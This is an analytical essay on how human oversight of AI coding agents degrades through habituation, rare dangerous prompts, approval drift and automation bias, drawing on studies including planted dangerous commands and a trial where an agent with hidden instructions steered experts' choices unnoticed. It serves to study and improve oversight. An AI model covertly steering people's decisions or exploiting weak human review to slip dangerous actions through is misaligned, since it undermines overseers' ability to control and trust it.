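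Chrome users were quickest to dismiss the most common kind of SSL warning. It made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through them 57.4% of the time, about half within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the comparison is between types of error and doesn't track the same people over time.

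Akhawe and Felt also compared groups of users. They assumed, without checking, that Linux users and people who run experimental "nightly" versions of a browser were probably more technically skilled.

| Share of warnings clicked through | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
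| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Chrome SSL | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

The skilled groups often, but not always, ignored more warnings. Linux users could reasonably worry less about malware, since little of it targets Linux. That doesn't explain the phishing figures, because Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers' security, be more curious about blocked sites, or find warnings patronising. The data don't include how long anyone had used a browser, so they are evidence about technical skill rather than tenure.

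### Looking for something rare

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even with no time limit. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. When only 2% of displays contained a tool, people without that key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Many of the misses were hasty key presses that people recognised as mistakes a moment later.

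Their figures also show how little this has to do with eyesight. Let $H$ be the share of tools that people reported, and $F$ the share of tool-free displays in which they wrongly reported one. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. When half the displays contained a tool, people without the correction key found 90% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the other displays, which gives a $d'$ of about 3.7. When 2% contained one, they found 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06%, which also gives about 3.7. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that people could tell tools from birds as well as before and had just become much readier to answer "nothing there".

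Long professional experience doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

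The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real. The study had no beginners to compare them with, so experience might still reduce the effect.

Dangerous commands may be far rarer than 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

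### Which effects a permission prompt triggers

A permission prompt mainly triggers habituation and the rare-target effect. In Mackworth's test, a participant who looked away for a second could miss a jump for good, whereas a prompt stops the agent and waits. The vigilance decrement better describes what happens to a developer who has turned prompts off and watches the agent run, ready to interrupt. This weakens the argument that experienced users can replace approving with watching, because attention to watching fades within half an hour. Answering prompts for a long time can still be tiring, but each prompt is also a small interruption.

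Habituation happens because the prompts look alike. The box, the wording and the possible answers are nearly the same whether the agent wants to run the tests or clear a database. The rare-target effect depends on how few of the prompts are dangerous. The 0.1% danger rate in the earlier example is in the range where players of the luggage game missed most items. A developer needs some experience to learn how rare danger is, but after that neither a night's sleep nor a redesigned box will change that rate.

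Practice may help people notice some dangers. The National Academies describe a study by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then stayed steady throughout a session. A developer might learn to react automatically to a command that always looks the same, such as one that deletes a whole directory. This would be much harder with `node scripts/reset-db.js`, because the danger is in another file.

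### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's 2026 experiment directly tested how people respond to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then had auto mode, its automated reviewer, judge the same commands.

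The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
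| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The 17% is arguably more important than the fall to 5%. If everyone had done as well as the people tested early, the group would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved more than four in five. Repetition within the session therefore explains only a small part of the failure to stop commands. Some testers may have arrived with habits from other coding tools, and others may have stopped reading after two or three prompts, as the brain scans by Anderson and colleagues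 would suggest. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do harm.

The fall is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the two groups or say whether it chose the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who answered 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous command may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Even if the fall is real, any of the three effects could have caused it.

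### How far the result carries over

Testers who aren't working on their own code have less reason to be careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 64% of people using their own bank passwords heeded a warning, compared with 47% of all participants, most of whom were playing a role. Increasing the testers' catch rate by the same proportion would raise it from 13.6% to about 19%, still far below 89%.

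Other features of the experiment probably made dangerous commands easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A developer would probably do worse on a command that looks routine. Auto mode probably would too, since it missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test and 11% here.

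Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or tell whether they missed the danger or noticed it and approved the commands anyway.

Because each person saw only one command, the experiment can't show how much testers differ. About one in seven testers might read every prompt and catch nearly all dangerous commands, or every tester might catch about one in seven dangerous commands. In the first case, planted tests could identify the good supervisors and it might make sense to rely on them, but in the second there would be none to find.

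Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result too. Before the data came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu had already told Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, that the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic's choice of commands, testers and environment could all have widened the gap. But an outside vendor recorded the answers, and these choices seem unlikely to explain most of the difference between 143 and 937.

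The experiment measured repetition only within a session, which is its most serious limitation for judging long-time users. Attention partly recovers overnight, so the fall from 17% to 5% does not imply that users catch nothing after months of use. The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues is better evidence that some of the loss builds up from week to week, but it lasted only three weeks and involved app permissions.

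The testers' 13.6% is also well below the catch rates in two smaller experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were malicious, people using the plainest screen caught 45% of the malicious ones. In Yan's study, where 7 out of 18 actions went too far, people who were asked about every action caught 60% of those that did. The tasks and participants differed too much for a proper comparison, but people did worst where danger was rarest, as the rare-target effect predicts.

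### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

Many proposals for loosening oversight rely on people reading the remaining prompts properly once the routine ones are gone. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Plans appear much less often, so this difference is consistent with people reading prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. It doesn't prove that they do, because plans also give people more to disagree with.

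Rejection rates are also misleading here because they depend on whether the software saves earlier approvals, a problem Akhawe and Felt noticed in browsers. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's faulty certificate, much as an allow rule does, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record a clickthrough rate of 50% and Chrome 90% for the same behaviour.

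The same thing would happen with a coding agent. Suppose a developer refuses 300 of 10,000 prompts a year, and 100 of those refusals are among the 500 riskiest prompts. Exempting the other 9,500 would raise the refusal rate from 3% to 20%, even if the developer read no more carefully. Only the share of known dangerous commands that the developer catches can show whether attention has improved.

There are still good reasons to expect some improvement from showing fewer prompts. People should habituate less and have more time to recover between prompts. In vigilance experiments, people detect a larger share of signals when the events they have to check come more slowly, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same.

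The rare-target effect should weaken only if the prompts that remain are more dangerous on average. Removing prompts at random would leave the danger rate at 0.1%, but if 7 of the developer's 10 dangerous commands are among the 500 remaining prompts, the rate rises to 1.4%. In the luggage game, that would be roughly the difference between spotting 27% of items and 92%. The developer's gain would probably be much smaller, because the game's percentages refer to each kind of item separately, and the seven dangerous commands might all be of different kinds.

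In Yan's experiment, people did no better after an automated reviewer removed some of the prompts, which is a reason not to be too optimistic about showing fewer. But the experiment didn't really test whether fewer prompts relieve fatigue, because even the full set of 18 was too small to tire anyone and danger was already common among them.

Making the remaining prompts harder to dismiss probably won't be enough. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome's warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help them find rare targets either, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, which gives some support to planted tests, though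 the bursts also raised false alarms.

Better design can make users more likely to heed warnings. eWeek reports that after Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of users who followed its advice rose from 37% to 61%. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest another easy change, which is to delay an approved command by a few seconds so the user can cancel it.

### An experiment that would decide it

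A randomised trial on developers' own projects could show whether fewer prompts restore attention. One group would keep every prompt. Another would see only about 500 a year, for risky kinds of action such as deletions and deployments. A third would also see about 500, but chosen at random, so that dangerous commands would be as rare among the prompts as before. An automated reviewer would check the actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

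Each developer would see one planted dangerous command, in a randomly chosen week over six months. The command would have to be one that could plausibly appear in any of the groups. More tests per person would spoil the comparison by making dangerous commands much less rare. One a month would make up 2.4% of a developer's 500 prompts.

If both groups with few prompts stopped more planted commands than the group with all of them, the cause would be the number of prompts. If only the group with risky prompts improved, the cause would be the higher danger rate, and choosing carefully which prompts to keep would be worthwhile. If neither improved, removing prompts would save time but wouldn't make people better at answering the rest.

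A trial with about 190 developers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 25%. Making that comparison separately for the first and last three months would take about 1,140 people, slightly more than Anthropic hired. The trial should also count refusals of harmless commands and any harm from actions that no longer trigger a prompt, because a developer could become very good at answering 500 prompts while those other actions caused damage. If it recruited both newcomers and people with years of use, it could also compare their catch rates, which Anthropic's experiment didn't do.

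## Whether experience improves judgement or only raises trust

A developer who approves more of an agent's work after a year may have become better at recognising sound work, or may have stopped looking for faults. The agent may also have improved, which would raise approvals even if the developer hadn't changed.

### What better judgement would look like

If the developer's trust still matches the agent's reliability, they approve more work only where the agent is reliable, and they catch its errors at least as often as before. If their trust has only grown, they approve more of everything, including faulty work.

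As with permission prompts, an approval rate can't separate these cases. In an invented example, a reviewer approves 28% of an agent's pull requests at first and 42% later. Any of three changes could produce the same rise:

| | Share of proposals that are faulty | Faulty proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Overall approval rate | Faulty approvals per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
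| At the start | 50% | 10% | 46% | 28% | 5 |
| Later, with better judgement | 50% | 10% | 74% | 42% | 5 |
| Later, with more trust | 50% | 20% | 64% | 42% | 10 |
| Later, with a better agent | 11% | 10% | 46% | 42% | 1 |

The reviewer is no worse at telling sound work from faulty work after becoming more trusting. Sensitivity ($d'$ in signal detection theory) stays at about 1.2. But the reviewer now approves changes on less evidence, and so lets through twice as many faulty ones.

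Lighter oversight would make sense for a reviewer whose judgement has improved. It might also make sense if the agent has improved, but then newcomers should get it too. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without knowing which of the agent's proposals were faulty, and most studies of experienced users don't measure that.

### Approval rates among 400 reviewers

The most detailed record of how people change as they gain experience comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026). The study covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The reviews are from January to July 2025, in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

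| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points compares the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, and a tenth is fewer than two reviews for a typical reviewer, who did 17. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller but steadier rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

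More than half of the 14.5 points came from a drop in reviews that only commented, which are neither approvals nor refusals. A pull request can go through several rounds of review, so someone who used to comment twice before approving and now comments once would go from an approval rate of 33% to 50% without accepting anything they would once have rejected. Fewer rounds could mean that reviewers took less care or that the agent needed less correction. Of the 400 people, 52 never approved a change, so some evidently leave approval to others.

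### Other explanations for the rise

Yu and colleagues tested several explanations for the rise in approval other than a change in the reviewers themselves. One was that everyone grew more lenient as 2025 went on, regardless of experience. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from both the date and the number of reviews the reviewer had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of these reviewers, and with the date for only 46%.

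This favours experience only slightly. A person's review count can only rise as the weeks pass, so the two measures move together, and about 17 reviews per person is very little data for a model to separate them. Experience can also improve the code. Some reviewers probably write the agent's instructions too, and Yang and colleagues showed how much better agents behave when the instructions state their limits. Someone who has learned to write clearer requests would rightly approve more of the results.

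Another possibility is that later pull requests were easier to review. Their median size stayed flat from month to month, which rules out a simple shift towards smaller changes. But size is a crude measure of difficulty and a very poor measure of quality, since even a one-line change can remove a password check.

The reviewers might also have become more lenient towards all code. To check this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. The approval rate for human work fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The rate for agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so general leniency can't explain the increase.

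But improving agents would also produce this pattern, so the comparison doesn't separate better code from greater trust. The fall of almost nine points in approval of human work is also odd. Perhaps maintainers gave the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones for people, which would push the two rates apart even if reviewers were as strict as before.

Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by 9.8 points for GitHub's Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. Yu and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one product wouldn't affect how people judged the others. However, the comparison covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and all the agents received updates in 2025. In the larger sample of repeat reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly distinguishable from zero. Devin's was 3.8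 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 8.3), and approval of Codex and Cursor barely changed.

### Fewer comments and unknown quality

Yu and colleagues consider the 22% drop in comments on specific lines the best evidence that scrutiny fell. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before, so the pattern looks more like habituation than calibrated trust.

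The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers mostly comment on problems. If the code got better, the same reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Calibrated trust should also reduce inspection somewhat, since much of the point of trusting reliable work is to spend less effort checking it. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduction may be rational, but they don't think all of it was.

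The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That probably reflects a longer queue, because the figure includes the time before the reviewer opened the page. Nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

The study's main gap is that it doesn't measure code quality. The agents' code may have improved enough over those seven months to justify approving more of it, or the reviewers may have been letting more faulty code through. The data fit either explanation, or a mixture, and Yu and colleagues say they can't establish the cause.

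Filling the gap wouldn't require a new experiment, because experienced engineers could re-review a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing the dates or the original verdicts. Their reviews would show roughly how much of the code was faulty in each period, and how much of the faulty code the original reviewers had stopped. If the original reviewers had stopped 80% of the faulty changes early on and 60% later, their judgement would have got worse, even if the agents had improved. Counting later bug fixes and reversals would take less work but would miss faults that nobody had found.

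Until someone does this, some loss of scrutiny seems likely, given how quickly people habituate to repeated warnings.

### Rotation, audits and dashboards

Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies for teams that rely on human review, but they tested none of them. One is to rotate reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of the agents' work. This is almost the opposite of a tenure rule, since it takes reviews away from the people who have done the most. A drawback is that some reviews would go to people who know the project less well, and who are less likely to notice errors such as a configuration file that points at the wrong database.

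In a streak audit, a second person would recheck any long run of approvals by one person. This could work for pull requests. At an approval rate of 42.4%, a reviewer whose decisions were independent of each other would approve five in a row only about 1.4% of the time, so a longer streak would be worth checking. Streak audits would be close to useless for permission prompts. At a 97% approval rate, even a user who read every prompt carefully would have about a one in five chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

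The third idea is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later turned up in the code. It is the most likely of the three to improve calibration, because reviewers would see from the defects whether their extra approvals had been mistakes. The approval rate alone could easily mislead them.

### Developers who know about the risks

A survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, did not clearly show that people who were careful about one part of an agent's work were careful about the rest, or that people who had seen things go wrong checked more. We would expect both if experience sharpened judgement in general.

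In the survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Careful reviewers' odds of often doing so might be well under half those of other developers, or slightly higher.

Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that cautious people are more likely to inspect diffs.

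Users were somewhat more careful with riskier actions. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services. That order is roughly right, but the range is narrow, and internet access is also risky because an agent can use it to send private data out.

Most respondents (147) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as code with passwords written into it. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns.

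The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more would be expected both to hear of more incidents and to approve more without looking. After adjustment, the odds of approving without looking were 2.76 times as high for people aware of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Starting from 43%, that would be equivalent to about 68%.

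Knowing about an incident probably doesn't make anyone careless. Some developers may know about incidents because they approved actions without looking and an incident followed. Others may tend to select more options in surveys. The adjustment for how much developers used agents also relied on their own estimates. Still, if learning about failures made people much more careful, it would be surprising for developers who knew of incidents to report so much more approval without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

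The survey gives little evidence that these developers had other protections in place. Developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. More than half of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but nobody has tested whether this makes up for the unread prompts.

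The survey only adjusted for length of use, so it doesn't show whether people who have used agents longer approve more. The median respondent had used agents for 12 months, and all respondents reported their own habits only once.

### Skill in the subject

Experience can mean years of doing the work or years of using AI to do it. A doctor who has read scans for twenty years may be new to the software, and a recent graduate may never have worked without it. There is better evidence that skill in the work protects people from a system's mistakes than that experience with AI does.

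Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
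|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the system was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones. A hospital that assessed its staff only on days when the system made no mistakes could not tell which of them to rely on.

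Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Moderate experience helped very little, so the benefit may take many years to develop. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 participants, divided into three groups. The radiologists were grouped by their experience of mammography, so the results support giving people more latitude because they know the work well, but not because they have used the software for a long time.

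A small study with an AI agent suggests the same thing. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying skill in data science used the same agent on the same hiring test, which a major US company gives to applicants, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's work.

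This complicates the finding from Claude Code that people with more expertise at a task set off longer chains of work and still succeeded more often. Both findings can be true if experts know when to let an agent run and when to slow it down. Talking aloud may also have made the 20 participants more careful than they would be working alone.

### Analysts and an agent with a preference

Skill seems to offer less protection in the many expert decisions that have no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial from October 2026 with 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

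The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended extending the programme to every farm or closing it. Along the way they had to make four choices between defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
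- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by how much each group changed over time
- whether to cover the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by how much they produced

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also told the agent not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about any of this, and none of them guessed.

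The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had made no difference. This rate would result if the agent had determined 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% without regard to its view.

Many analysts probably had no opinion to begin with. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed minds. Analysts who had already picked a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with only about 7% when it agreed.

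The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's view on that question moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can apparently influence a conclusion a good deal by influencing the steps that lead to it.

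Few of the analysts seemed to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask developers how closely they supervise AI systems, including the one by Wu and colleagues.

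### Whether deference was a mistake

Following the agent wasn't an error in this trial, because both options were always defensible. The analysts may also have been right to rely on it for the technical work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who noticed that the agent wrote good code might reasonably have given weight to its opinions too.

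The trial therefore measured deference rather than missed errors. A permission prompt for the database script is different because one answer destroys the customer records. People might resist an agent more firmly when it is plainly wrong, although the radiologists mostly didn't.

IT之家 reports that the analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise and education didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence on them, and neither did lower trust in AI. But 50 people are too few to find anything but a large difference. If the more experienced half followed the agent less often than the other half, the trial would probably miss a gap smaller than about 14 points (the gap between 79% and 93%, for example), even if each analyst's four choices were independent.

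The range of skill was also limited. Everyone had a background in the method, though nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Nobody was an expert in farming. Someone who had spent a career with agricultural cooperatives might have had firm views on whether to measure yield per hectare, and that kind of knowledge is closer to what developers know about their own projects.

Some features of the trial probably exaggerate the agent's influence on any one choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But even without the hidden instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so in ordinary use it would push every analyst in the same direction. Anthropic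 also had less to gain from this result than from its comparisons between auto mode and human reviewers.

KIberblick relays suggestions for making deference easier to notice. An agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Analysts could write down which way they lean before they ask. These are easy enough to try, and none depends on how experienced the person is.

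### Experience with AI itself

The published results on which analysts deferred to AI cover their skill in the subject and their trust in AI, but not how long they had worked with agents. There is much less evidence about the effect of time spent working with agents, which is the experience that a rule loosening oversight for longer-serving users would be based on.

People seem to grant AI systems more autonomy as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users turn on full auto-approve more often the more sessions they have completed, though they also interrupt more. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy, as were those more tolerant of risk. Neither result shows whether people extended the extra trust to tasks where it was warranted.

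*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), reports the largest experiment to connect AI experience with mistakes. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an initial answer, received advice from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared the results with each participant's background in AI, which combined knowledge of AI with experience of using it.

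People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

If developers follow the same curve, the worst time to relax their prompts would be soon after they become comfortable with the agent, which is when many of them would most want to. A much later threshold might be safer, but only if users had learned something about how AI fails by then. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so their curve isn't evidence that people move along it just by continuing to use a system. The people with the most background may have studied AI or worked in the field, and a developer could easily reach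 750 sessions without doing either.

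## What long use of driver assistance does to attention

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. This is called partial automation, and other examples are Tesla's simpler Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Researchers have filmed the same drivers for weeks as they got used to these systems. Research on coding agents mostly lacks this kind of evidence. Drivers usually became less attentive, but they drove far fewer miles in these studies than the number at which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed to relax Full Self-Driving's reminders to pay attention.

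### The 10,000-mile proposal

On 31 December 2022, the Twitter account @WholeMarsBlog suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta should be able to turn off the "steering wheel nag". Elon Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan." *Elon Musk Tweet Leads to Investigation of Tesla*, published by The Truth About Cars, reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, contacted Tesla about the exchange as part of an existing investigation into Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles with Autopilot on.

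The nag was a reminder to hold the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied the Autopilot version and described it in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). A sensor measured turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, the display flashed and prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car sounded increasingly loud and urgent alarms. Eventually the car slowed to a stop, and the driver lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

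Electrek's *Tesla plans to remove a Full Self-Driving Beta driver monitoring feature* described the "nag", a reminder to hold the wheel, as the worst part of Tesla's driver monitoring. The sensor measured force on the wheel, so drivers could get a reminder even while holding it. Tesla also tracked drivers' attention with a cabin camera, and one reader suspected that only the camera made anyone safer. In an IIHS study, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which supports the complaint about the sensor.

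Critics replied that the sensor was a backup, and that Tesla shouldn't remove it while NHTSA was investigating how well the company's systems worked. In *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* (2023), the OECD's incident monitor classed the plan as a hazard because less monitoring could plausibly lead to accidents. A crude second check can still be useful if it catches some of the drivers who fool the first.

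The argument that the camera makes the wheel sensor redundant applies equally to new and experienced drivers, so it doesn't justify a mileage threshold. A 10,000-mile threshold makes sense only if experienced drivers need less reminding, and nobody in the Twitter exchange gave evidence that they do.

A better reason to trust those particular drivers was that almost all of them must have passed a safety test. Until November 2022, Tesla required the test for entry to the programme, and few people who joined later could have reached 10,000 miles by New Year's Eve. But this reason supports testing people rather than counting their miles, and it would have weakened as drivers who had never taken the test reached the threshold.

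### What replaced the reminder

Tesla appears never to have introduced the mileage option. Its current US manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, mentions no mileage threshold and states that drivers can't disable the camera monitoring. Tesla instead dropped the routine reminder for both new and experienced drivers. In an older edition of the manual, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but it now tells them to stay attentive and be ready to take over.

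Drivers now get a warning if they repeatedly look away from the road or the camera detects a handheld device. The request to turn the wheel appears only when the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms. Tesla still requires hands on the wheel at all times in its manual for the 2012–2020 Model S, which describes no camera monitoring.

How strictly Tesla's Full Self-Driving monitors the driver varies with the driving style the user picks. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026), a tester used the centre screen for about 31 seconds in the fast "Hurry" profile before getting a warning. Warnings came sooner in the more aggressive "Mad Max" profile. An earlier test in the calmer "Standard" profile included 80 seconds of scrolling on a phone without a warning. These were informal tests, and 80 seconds is alarmingly long, but it makes some sense to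 monitor drivers more closely when the car drives more aggressively.

Drivers who ignore several warnings get a "strikeout" and lose the system for the rest of the trip. Under the US manual, Tesla suspends the system for a week after five strikeouts, and it removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. A driver who gets one strikeout every four days could therefore get about 90 a year without a suspension.

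The rules used to be stricter. The 2021 release notes in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension* set the limit at three. The Truth About Cars reports that Tesla cut suspensions from six months to two weeks around the time of Musk's tweet. Both changes applied regardless of the driver's mileage.

Tesla also counts strikeouts by anyone who drives the car. If it had counted miles the same way, a newly licensed teenager could have turned off the reminder because a parent had driven 10,000 miles.

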